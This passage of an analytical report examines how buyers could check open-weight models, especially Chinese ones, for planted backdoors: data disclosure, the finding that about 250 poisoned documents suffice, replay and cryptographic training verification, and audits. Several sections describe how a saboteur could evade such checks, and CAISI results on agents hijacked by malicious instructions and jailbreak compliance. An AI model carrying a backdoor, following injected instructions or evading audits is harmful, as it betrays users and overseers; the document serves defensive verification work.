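Few well-known open models come with their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

In December 2025 Stanford HAI compared models from the main Chinese developers: Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. All four came with open weights, architecture and code, and their technical reports appeared within about two and a half weeks of launch. DeepSeek later published a second, peer-reviewed report with 12 pages on safety. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) still classes all four families as open-weight rather than open-source, because their developers disclose only some of their data and methods.

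| Release | Parameters in the largest model | Pretraining text | How outsiders get the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | 32 billion | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens | Download the text as the model read it |
| Apertus (Swiss public consortium) | 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens | Rebuild it with published scripts |
| Marin 535B | 535 billion | 18 trillion tokens | Collect it from the original publishers, using Marin's list and code |
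| Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 | 235 billion to 1 trillion | Varies | They can't, beyond what the reports describe |

Olmo 3 has the fullest public record of its training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released its exact training text, the 9-trillion-token pool from which they drew most of that text, the post-training data, code, training logs and every intermediate checkpoint. Users can trace a line of the model's reasoning back to the training text it may have come from.

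Marin has shown that this kind of openness is possible for a much bigger model. Its 535-billion-parameter model finished pretraining on November 5, 2026, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026). *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the team also documented the run publicly as it happened, including the data and the results they expected. Records made during training are better evidence than records released afterwards, because a saboteur would have to settle on a false story before knowing how the training would turn out.

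Open projects tend to lag behind. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts a smaller Marin model nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size. One reason is that very little good data is public for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for completed tasks. But a fully open model can come close to a comparable Chinese one. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the strongest Olmo 3 model scored 96.2%, compared with 95.4% for Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model.

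Public or non-profit money funds all three open projects, so they have little revenue to protect. They prove that a developer can publish its data, but they are weaker evidence about whether a company that depends on income from its models could afford to.

### What an honest developer gives up

The data recipe is among a developer's most valuable trade secrets. A competitor that copied Marin's mixture would get the results of more than 1,000 experiments without running them. Some of the data may also have been expensive. Feuer writes that newer commercial labs buy private datasets from brokers, and their contracts presumably don't allow them to give the data away.

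Publishing the data also creates copyright risk. Authors and publishers can search the corpus for their own work, and posting the text online makes another copy of it. The open projects reduce this risk by restricting what they train on. *Apertus* (2025) describes removing pages from older web collections if their owners had since asked AI companies not to crawl them, and dropping post-training data with restrictive licenses. Marin uses only data whose license is broadly permissive or explicitly allows model training. A company that was less careful would have to train a new model to reduce the risk, because the data it publishes must be what the model was trained on.

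Privacy is an even harder problem, because the company can't take back personal information once others have copied it. Text from the web contains names, addresses and medical stories, and post-training data may include customers' conversations with an earlier model.

None of these costs depends on whether the model contains sabotage, so they only make honest developers less willing to publish.

### Distillation as a reason for secrecy

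Chinese developers have another reason to keep their data private, and it has become much stronger in 2026. The data could show that they trained their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a common technique called distillation. American companies' terms of use forbid customers to build competing models this way. Just Security reports that in February OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied such accusations, TechRadar reported.

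In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) went further, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. These companies include the developers of all four model families in the table above. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already warned in the summer that Chinese companies could face sanctions for distillation.

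A company that had distilled an American model would reveal evidence against itself by releasing its post-training data. Copied answers are often recognizable because some mention the model that wrote them and others closely match what that model still writes. In the earlier example, an honest developer gained 100 from buyers' trust and paid 40 for the signal. If publishing also exposed it to sanctions and lawsuits with an expected cost of 80, the signal would cost 120, and the developer would not publish even though its model was clean.

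The more widespread distillation is, the less a buyer can conclude about backdoors from a developer's refusal to publish. Suppose that every saboteur keeps its data private, and that 60% of honest developers would publish if they had copied nothing. If none of them has copied, a buyer who started with a 2% estimate of sabotage should raise it to 4.9% for a developer that doesn't publish. If four fifths of the honest developers have trained on American models' answers and dare not publish, only 12% of honest developers publish, and the buyer should raise the estimate to only 2.3%.

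Publication might also help a company that US officials had wrongly accused. The agencies' advisory puzzlingly lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025. Complete training data could settle such questions. But a company can't easily prove that its data is complete, and one that had copied only some of the answers it was accused of copying would still be admitting part of the accusation.

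The advisory also recommends that American companies subtly alter their answers to customers they suspect of distillation, to make copying less useful. A Chinese developer that collected these answers could be training on deliberately degraded text. If a buyer later found an odd weakness in the model, it might have come from the Chinese developer, an American countermeasure or chance. Publishing the training data would help buyers identify the source, but the developer would have to admit to the copying.

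### Looking for 250 documents

If a developer publishes everything anyway, the chance of detecting poisoned data depends on how much of it there is and how different it looks from the rest of the data.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned text a saboteur needs. Earlier research had assumed the poison must make up a fixed percentage of the training text, which would mean an impractically large amount for a big model. The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they ran every combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

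The poisoned documents trained the models to write normally until a trigger phrase appeared and then produce gibberish, a harmless backdoor that was easy to measure. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by how much less predictable a model's writing became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale counted as noticeable, and the poisoned models exceeded 200.

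The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens altogether. That was 0.00016% of the text for the 13-billion-parameter model. In a corpus of one trillion tokens it would be

420,000 / 1,000,000,000,000 = 0.000042%,

or about one token in 2.4 million. Marin's large model read 46.1 million tokens at each of roughly 390,000 training steps, by Dial's figures, so all 250 documents together would fill less than 1% of a single step. Nobody would notice them in a chart of the model's progress.

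An attacker may sometimes need more than 250 documents. The largest training set in the experiments had 260 billion tokens, and Marin's is about 70 times larger. Producing gibberish is also much cruder than writing a subtle security hole for one customer, which might take more examples. In a separate experiment, the researchers taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the behavior slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. But even a hundred times as many documents would be a tiny part of a modern corpus.

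Inspectors could not realistically find poisoned documents by reading at random. Marin's deduplicated collection has about 16 billion documents, so 250 poisoned ones would be about one in 65 million. An inspector who read one document a minute, full time, would need about 380 years for an even chance of finding one.

Computers can read everything, however, so the size of the corpus is a smaller obstacle than it looks. At ten cents per million tokens, screening a trillion tokens with an AI model would cost $100,000. If the model wrongly flagged one clean document in 100,000, Marin's collection would produce about 160,000 false alarms, which one person could read in less than a year and a half. Inspectors can also skip text they recognize from widely used public datasets, if others have already examined it, and concentrate on what the developer added. Once they find one poisoned document, they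 can search for its trigger and probably find the rest.

Whether a screener can recognize the poison matters much more. Gibberish after an odd phrase is easy to notice, but a code sample with a security hole doesn't stand out, because the web is full of bad code written by people who meant no harm. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that poisoned post-training data can survive inspection even by checkers who know about the poisoning, and they recommend auditing the trained model as well. A buyer therefore can't assume that a corpus is clean just because many people have inspected it and found nothing.

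A developer might publish its pretraining text but withhold its post-training data, where copied answers are most likely to be. Buyers should give this little credit, because a developer hiding sabotage could withhold the same data. In post-training experiments, Souly and colleagues taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Post-training sets are also much smaller than pretraining sets, so a saboteur who could hide only one part of the data would lose little by choosing the post-training set.

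### What years of searching could add

Defenders of publication can reply that even if a search finds nothing today, anyone who has copied the data can search it again when better tools exist or when a model does something suspicious. A saboteur who published poisoned data would therefore have to fool future inspectors as well as today's.

If each year's new tools have an independent 5% chance of exposing the poison, the probability of detection is about 10% after two years, 40% after ten, and 74% after 26, which is the level the earlier example required for deterrence. Late detection also deters less than that example assumed, because by then the saboteur may have got what it wanted from the model and the managers who approved the sabotage may have retired. The risk of later exposure matters more to a company that wants to stay in business for decades than to one that needs a backdoor for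 a single operation.

Buyers still benefit if poisoned data is discovered later, because they can remove the model, look for damage and take the discovery into account when judging the company's other models. If the records show which dataset each document came from, investigators may also be able to tell whether an outsider or the developer planted the poisoned documents. An outsider is a more likely source if a document came with a public dataset used by many developers than if it appears only in the company's private additions.

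But published data stays available only if somebody keeps a copy. Marin deliberately does not host copies of other people's datasets, so that their creators stay in control, and Held acknowledges that this makes exact reproduction impossible once a creator removes something. One of Marin's sources, a large collection of computer code, regularly drops files whose authors have opted out. Such removals make investigation harder, and a saboteur could exploit this by quietly withdrawing an incriminating document under the pretense of honoring an opt-out request.

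Storing the data would not be difficult. At about four bytes per token, 18 trillion tokens take up about 72 terabytes, which a university could store on a modest set of disks. A trusted archive could keep a complete copy for investigators, while the public version left out removed documents. If the developer also published a fingerprint of every document at release, anyone could later see which ones had disappeared, and the archive could show that its copies were the originals.

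### Pipelines without data, and data without a link to the weights

A developer that can't publish its data might publish only its pipeline. This avoids posting copyrighted text, private information or copied answers, although it still gives away know-how. How much it proves depends on where the data comes from. If the pipeline draws on fixed versions of public datasets, as Marin's mostly does, outsiders can rebuild nearly the same corpus, so publishing the code is almost as informative as publishing the data. If it draws on the company's own web crawl and purchased collections, outsiders can learn only how the company would treat a document, not which documents it had.

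Experts can use a published data pipeline to judge how well a model is protected from sabotage by outsiders. They can test whether the filters catch known kinds of poisoned text and suggest improvements, which may make such sabotage less likely. The pipeline provides almost no evidence about whether the developer is honest, because a dishonest developer could publish excellent filters and then add 250 poisoned documents after the last filter.

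A saboteur could use the same trick when publishing what it claims is the full data, by leaving out the poisoned documents and releasing the other 16 billion, all of them genuine. Inspectors searching the published data would then have zero probability of finding the poisoned documents.

Retraining the model from the published data would not easily expose the omission. Olmo 3's main 32-billion-parameter model took 56 days to train on 1,024 processors, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million, and larger models cost far more. Even a buyer who paid for retraining would get slightly different weights, because computers round numbers as they calculate and different machines add them in different orders, creating tiny discrepancies that build up during training. Donaghy and colleagues point out that an outsider who follows a published recipe exactly therefore can't confirm that it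 produced the released model. The buyer would need a way to link the data to the weights to tell whether the discrepancies came from rounding or from a few hundred missing documents.

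## Proving that the published recipe produced the released weights

Few outsiders could afford to check a frontier model by training it again. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) cite estimates of $60 million to $120 million for training Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B, which used 16,384 processors. Most developers also withhold the training data, and even if a buyer had it, rounding differences could keep the retrained weights from matching the released ones.

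### Why an honest rerun gives different weights

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 after each addition, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

Real computers keep more digits, but training involves enormous sums of this kind. A graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip used for most training, splits each sum among thousands of small calculating units and combines the partial results in an order that depends on its design. Two kinds of GPU can therefore get slightly different totals from the same numbers. Donaghy and colleagues list other causes. When chips multiply two numbers and add a third, some round once and others twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Different chips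 also generate different random numbers from the same seed, the starting value meant to make them repeatable.

The discrepancies build up because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Comparing the two models' behavior instead of their weights wouldn't solve the problem, since a dormant backdoor would leave nearly all their answers alike.

### Earlier proofs of training

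Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a run in pieces. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves copies of the weights during training and a verifier reruns selected stretches to see whether each copy leads to roughly the next one. They designed it to settle disputes over model ownership, so it only had to defeat a thief who did less computation than the real trainer. A saboteur, by contrast, has trained the model and lies only about the data. The verifier also has to accept small mismatches caused by rounding, and the mismatches from a few poisoned documents might be no larger. Other researchers soon found ways to forge the records, for example by choosing supposedly random starting weights that were close to the final ones.

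*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method called proof-of-training-data for detecting lies about what a model was trained on. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it was recently trained on. If the developer truthfully reports which text it used between two saved copies, the later copy should therefore predict that text noticeably better than the earlier one, and this improvement should fade as training continues. The developer also has to fix the starting weights and the order of the data in advance, so that it can't work backwards from the finished model to a plausible history. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run.

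The memory test can expose a document that the developer falsely claimed to have used, because the model would show no memory of it. The test is much worse at exposing secretly added documents, because the model's memory of the declared ones would look normal. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient verifier is almost certain to miss a false record that differs from the truth in only a few examples, and a backdoor may need only a few hundred. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed having the training chips log snapshots of the weights. This would make it harder to invent a whole run, but the verifier would still have to confirm the data by retraining samples of the run.

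### Replaying Open-1B exactly

A verifier who could reproduce a training step exactly would not have to tolerate small mismatches. In September 2026, Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters whose pretraining anyone can check this way.

They began with a software library, RepOps, that makes every chip add numbers in the same order, round at the same points and compute random numbers by the same formula. Where chips differ in what they can do, all of them match the least capable one, so Nvidia's GPUs also treat extremely small numbers as zero. Each step was split across 48 GPUs, so results from different machines are also added in a fixed order.

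Next they set a fixed order for the data. Ordinary training software distributes documents differently depending on the number of processors, so someone checking the run on one machine would get different batches. Open-1B's software arranges all the training text in a single sequence that depends only on the published documents and a published seed, 42. Each training step uses the next part of that sequence, usually 1,152 pieces of 4,096 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens.

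At every step, the software also computed hashes of the text it had just read, the weights, and the other numbers that carry over to the next step. Gensyn published these hashes, together with full copies of the model from every hundredth step.

An auditor can download one of those copies, recompute the next step on a single machine, even a Mac, and compare the hashes. That machine runs in sequence the computations that the 48 GPUs ran in parallel, and adds up the results in the same order. If Gensyn had used an undeclared document in that step, the weights would almost certainly differ slightly and the hashes would not match. To check a step between two saved copies, the auditor has to start from the earlier copy and recompute every step up to it, so it makes sense to check a hundred steps at a time.

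Replaying the whole run on one machine would take too long, so Gensyn wants many auditors to replay different steps. By the team's speed measurements, a high-end Nvidia H100 GPU would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and almost two and a half years for all 80,957. About 800 of these GPUs, each replaying a different stretch of the run, could finish in roughly two days. If honest auditors matched every step, starting from the random weights that the published seed determines, they would rule out undeclared data anywhere in the pretraining.

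The audit is reliable only if the auditors are honest. A saboteur could pose as dozens of volunteers and vouch for the steps it poisoned, so a cautious buyer should count only results from auditors it trusts, or replay some steps itself. Auditors also depend on RepOps, Gensyn's proprietary software, to check Gensyn's own work.

### The price of exact replay

Pretraining Open-1B on 400 billion tokens took 29.5 days, including 27.8 days of actual training. Ai2's figures for Olmo 3 imply a price of about $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, the 48 GPUs cost around $68,000 for the full 29.5 days.

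Donaghy and colleagues estimate that reproducibility made training about five times slower than with well-optimized standard software. That figure excludes hashing, which added about six seconds per step and brought the slowdown to nearly sevenfold. Standard software could have processed the same text on the same machines in about four days. The team expects to eliminate nearly all the extra hashing time by moving that work onto the GPUs.

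The model also performs worse than it could have. To save time, the team did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, and by the end of training the model predicted text measurably less well than a 16-bit version with the same design and data. The slow pace also limited how much text the team could train on. Ai2 trained OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size, on ten times as much. On a standard set of ten tests, Open-1B averaged 50.1 points and OLMo 2 1B averaged 61.5.

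These costs are tolerable for a small research model, but a fivefold increase would make the signal too expensive for many honest frontier developers. In the earlier example, buyers' trust was worth $100 million to an honest developer. If its training run normally cost $10 million, exact replay would add $40 million and leave it with a gain of $60 million. If the run normally cost $25 million, replay would add $100 million and leave no gain.

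Much of the expense comes from requiring the same result on every kind of chip. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that getting identical results on identical hardware added only 1.6% to 8.2% to the cost of training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, although one common way of splitting larger models among processors still runs much slower when made repeatable. A developer that required identical results only on identical hardware would spend far less, but its auditors would need the same chips. That would be awkward for an American auditor if a Chinese company had trained on Chinese chips.

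Verifiers could also tolerate small rounding differences. *OVIG* (2026) describes a check that compares a replay on different hardware with the recorded run and allows for the drift that occurs even when both runs are honest. The developer then doesn't need the special arithmetic, but a saboteur could hide changes within whatever margin the verifier allows, and very small changes may be enough.

### How many steps an auditor has to replay

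An auditor who can't cover the whole run can replay a random sample. Suppose k steps contain undeclared data, and the auditor replays each step with probability f. The chance of missing any one of the bad steps is 1 − f, so the chance of missing all of them is (1 − f)ᵏ, and the detection probability is

p = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If the auditor replays 1% of the steps and a saboteur has put one poisoned document in each of 250 steps, the chance of replaying at least one poisoned step is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or 92%. If the saboteur has put the same documents into ten steps, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 10%.

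| Steps with undeclared data | Detection if the auditor replays 1% | Detection if the auditor replays 10% | Share to replay for 74% detection | Share to replay for 99.5% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 92% | Over 99.9% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 13% | 41% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 74% | 99.5% |

The two right-hand columns use the thresholds from the earlier examples, 74% to deter the saboteur and 99.5% to satisfy a critical user who assumes every saboteur will try. On a run that cost $60 million to $120 million, replaying 41% of the steps would cost about $25 million to $49 million.

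The saboteur chooses k and can concentrate the poison in a few steps. A typical Open-1B step has room for more than ten times the 250 poisoned documents used in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Putting them all in one step might weaken the backdoor, because the model would adjust its weights only once in response and later training might gradually erase the effect. But a saboteur that used ten steps to be safe would still escape a check of 1% of steps nine times out of ten.

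Auditors could try to guess which training steps were tampered with. In *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the auditor ranks steps by how unusual their recorded errors and weight changes are, then samples the unusual ones more heavily. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, the steps flagged as unusual included 9 of the 15 in which the researchers had secretly changed the size of the adjustments, but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped the adjustment. When the ranking missed all the skipped steps, the guided audit took 38% longer than random sampling to reach the same chance of detection. Poisoned documents that resemble ordinary text may be just as hard to detect. The ranking also relies on records that the developer writes.

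### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), also from September 2026, describes a system that does most of the checking on the developer's own computers while the model trains. The system produces a record that a buyer can verify without retraining anything.

Before training starts, the system records fingerprints of the starting weights and of the program that will update them. At each step, it records fingerprints of the model's state before the step, the text the model is about to read, and the model's state afterwards. It then draws a random number that gives the step a 1% chance of being checked. To check a step, the system restores the earlier state, reruns the declared program on the declared text and compares the results. The developer can't follow the declared recipe only on the checked steps, because it doesn't learn which they are until the system has recorded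 their fingerprints. The system signs each record with a single-use key and includes a hash of the previous record, so an altered record would no longer match the hash in the next one.

Hashing billions of weights in full at every step would be slow, so the system multiplies each table of weights by a fixed, narrower table of random numbers and hashes the much smaller result, which Liu and Sharma call a sketch. To swap in different weights, a developer would have to leave the sketch unchanged. They prove that this would require altering many weights at once, which spot checks of individual weights are more likely to catch. They also used an optimization program to try to change the behavior of a 100-million-parameter model without disturbing its sketch, but the sketch exposed every altered model they reported.

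They tested the system on models with up to 2.02 billion parameters. Training the largest on two GPUs took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory than usual, far less overhead than Open-1B's. These measurements covered only 100 million tokens of training. The system also does much of its bookkeeping while the GPUs wait for each other, so the overhead could be higher in runs with less waiting.

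The system caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or replace training text in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. But Liu and Sharma spread their changes evenly over the run, so a check of 1% of the steps had many chances to find one. If a saboteur put all its undeclared text in ten steps, the probability of detection under the sampling formula would again be about 10%. The sketches would not help, because they record the weights that the undeclared text produced.

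The low overhead also depends on strong assumptions about trust. The checking program runs on machines that the developer controls completely. To prevent the developer from faking the program's signatures, the researchers scramble its code and assume that nobody can forge its behavior, extract the code or modify it without breaking the record. That may be enough for the public leaderboard of research models they have built. But a saboteur with a government's help could spend months taking the program apart and, if it succeeded, could sign any training history it chose.

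The verifier also needs the model's complete starting state. Random starting weights are easy to trust if a public seed generates them. But if training starts from an existing model, as when Anysphere built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model, the training record can't show whether that model already had a backdoor.

An honest Chinese developer might refuse to install this system in its training cluster. Liu and Sharma developed it at Microsoft Research, and it is secure only if the developer's engineers can't understand part of the software they are running. The developer would have to trust foreign software it couldn't fully inspect, much as an American buyer of a Chinese model does.

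### Why zero-knowledge proofs cost so much more

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the scrambled program. It is a piece of data that lets anyone verify that a stated computation was done correctly, without seeing the private inputs. The checker relies on mathematics rather than on a program, a chip or an auditor. In principle, a developer could prove that it trained the released weights on text with a particular hash without showing anyone the text. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to fine-tuning, a form of post-training on a limited set of examples. The proof fails if the developer swaps in a forbidden example, skips an update or changes a setting.

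Such a proof takes seconds at most to check but far longer to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step on models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. One reason is that proofs use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, often very large ones, whereas AI chips are fast because they use short, rounded numbers. A proof also has to account for every intermediate result, not only the weights. For one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, those results take up about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the proving software has to fingerprint all of them and move them on and off the chip.

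Those fine-tuning steps adjust only a small add-on to a fixed model, whereas pretraining changes all the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one full training step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods would make a training run about 500,000 times as expensive. At that rate, a $60 million run would cost $30 trillion.

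Such proofs can also reveal more than a developer wants. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), they hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving only how well a finished model scores on text that an auditor picks after the developer has committed to the weights. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the parts of the proof they measured took 131 seconds. Such a proof is useful for a company that keeps its weights secret, but it adds almost nothing for an open-weight model, because anyone can run the test directly and a dormant backdoor would not affect the score.

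Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that a developer prove only a random sample of the operations in a pretraining run. The developer would commit to its data, design and starting weights in advance and publish hashes of intermediate results as it trained. Independent devices on the network cables would record hashes of the traffic between machines, so that the developer couldn't fabricate a run. An auditor would then pick operations at random, and the developer would have to prove that they matched both sets of hashes.

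The team estimates that this would add 2% to 10% to the developer's costs on a $100 million training run, and that a usable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029. Nobody has built the system yet, and the plan lists thirteen unsolved problems. The first version would also exclude mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. These include DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, so the design would initially not cover many of the models that worry American officials.

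### From one billion parameters to the frontier

A common rule of thumb estimates the computation in a training run as six operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters active for each token. For Open-1B, that gives 6 × 1.61 billion × 400 billion, or about 3.9 × 10²¹ operations. Moonshot's July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 lists 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens.

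| Training run | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Compared with Open-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing test by Liu and Sharma | 2.02 billion | 100 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1/3,200 |
| Open-1B | 1.61 billion | 400 billion | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 770 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 9,800 |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many total weights as its predecessor, K2, so the gap has probably grown.

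A longer run is not much of a problem in itself, because auditors replay the ten-thousandth step in the same way as the first, but a larger cluster is harder to handle. On two machines with eight GPUs each, Open-1B's fixed-order method of combining results took 1.13 times as long as the standard method, but on six machines it took 3.54 times as long. Part of the increase came from using six machines, since the method works best with powers of two. But the number of rounds of communication also grows with the cluster, and Meta used the equivalent of about 2,000 such machines for Llama 3.1. Checks that tolerate small mismatches may also work poorly for mixture-of-experts models, because a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different part of the model.

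### Post-training and the developer's secrets

Open-1B's audit stops at the end of pretraining, so it would not reveal poison that a saboteur added in post-training. The proof has to cover every later step as well, up to the file that buyers download.

Verifying ordinary fine-tuning by replaying it seems feasible. *REPLAYAUDIT* replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters and got results identical to the last digit. Reinforcement learning is harder to verify because the model produces much of its own training material by attempting tasks, often with outside tools. To replay a step, an auditor would need a record of every random choice and every tool response, and would have to trust that the developer hadn't tampered with the responses.

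Replay also requires showing someone the data, code and intermediate weights for each step being checked. Gensyn published all of these, but a commercial developer would want to show them to as few people as possible. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests letting auditors evaluate random samples of previously committed records on computers with no outside connection. That could keep trade secrets from competitors, but it would be less reassuring to a company that had copied American models' answers, because the auditor might find some of them.

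The records in Liu and Sharma's system don't contain the training text, but anyone who already has a passage can use its fingerprint to check whether the model was trained on it. Anthropic, for example, could search for answers that Claude had given to suspicious accounts. A company wrongly accused of copying could clear itself much more convincingly this way than by publishing data that might be incomplete.

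### What a saboteur would do next

Even if developers could prove how they carried out their whole training runs, a saboteur could still hide poisoned examples in the declared data, and a replay would correctly confirm that the model had trained on them. But inspectors could then search for those examples, which they can't do when the developer has left them out of the published data.

The saboteur would choose the route less likely to expose it, so the overall detection probability is the lower of the two. If replay caught 99% of undeclared poison but inspectors had only a 10% chance of finding declared poison within two years, the overall probability would be 10%. If the risk of detection deterred no saboteurs, an honest developer would be only about 1.1 times as likely as a saboteur to pass both checks. Better replay could not raise that ratio, but better tools for searching the data could.

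Auditors can therefore now check how a language model was trained, if it has about a billion parameters and its developer planned for the check from the start. For frontier models, the obstacles seem to be more a matter of engineering, cost and secrecy than of fundamental impossibility, but no one has yet overcome them. The developers of today's leading Chinese models cannot go back and control the order of arithmetic in training runs that have already finished, so a company that wants to offer this kind of evidence for its next model has to decide to do so before training begins.

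## Third-party audits of the finished model

Outsiders can examine a finished model even if it's too late to make its training run replayable. They can run the model on chosen prompts and judge its answers, search its weights for signs of a backdoor, or review the developer's records and question its staff.

### What each kind of audit can find

| Audit | Access it needs | Sabotage it could reveal | Sabotage it would probably miss |
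|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral tests | The ability to send the model prompts | Harmful behavior under conditions the tester thinks to try | A backdoor with a trigger nobody would guess |
| Scans of the weights | The model file and enough computers to run it | Some backdoors whose trigger the auditor doesn't know | Backdoors unlike those the scanner's designers studied |
| Records and staff | The developer's cooperation | Poisoned data, orders to add it, signs of infiltration | Sabotage that its authors kept out of the records and don't talk about |

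Anyone can test or scan an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that this makes open models a promising subject for cooperation between the United States and China, because neither side has to rely on the other's claims. But a developer earns little credit for allowing these tests, since one that had sabotaged its model would face the same tests after releasing the weights. A developer can send a more credible signal by giving auditors more than the weights, such as copies of the model from before post-training, the training data, logs of who changed what, and private interviews with its engineers.

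Behavioral tests for backdoors depend on guessing the trigger. Buyers have some advantage, because sabotage aimed at a particular company would probably be triggered by something specific to it. A power company could give the model thousands of coding tasks with and without its own name, its suppliers' names and the standard headers of its files, and compare the results. That could expose a backdoor tied to the company's name, but not one triggered by an arbitrary phrase in a future email.

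The developer's records could reveal an instruction to add certain data, or a login by somebody who had no reason to access the data. Outsiders currently have little information of this kind. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from the Stanford University research center CRFM, gives the company a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data. The report quotes DeepSeek as saying that V3's base model was trained only on web pages and e-books, and also that the company gets licensed data from outside providers. Both statements may be true, but an auditor would need the contracts and storage logs to check them.

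Employees may know things that aren't in the records. If five people knew about sabotage and each independently had a 10% chance of telling an interviewer, the chance that at least one would tell is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. But a single engineer may be able to plant a backdoor by adding 250 documents to the training data, and people who fear their government have good reason to keep quiet. A dishonest developer can also edit its records before the auditors arrive, unless it published hashes of them during training. The best-known precedent for this kind of access is Huawei's evaluation center in Britain, where inspectors examined the company's source code.

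### What governments and independent testers have looked for

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, released five reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and the summer of 2026, by Just Security's count. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, versus 8% for the American models.

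Those weaknesses matter to users because an attacker could exploit them. But a developer can leave a model easy to hijack through carelessness. CAISI's key findings don't include a search for a planted backdoor. CAISI (2026) measured DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability and cost, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models.

CAISI's test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came closer to showing the problem of hidden conditions. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. An evaluator who worked only in English would have missed most of the effect. CAISI caught it because language is an obvious condition to vary, unlike the trigger of a well-made backdoor.

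In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to Just Security, it was the first Chinese model to receive a standalone assessment from the British institute. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only the model's ability to attack computers. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts.

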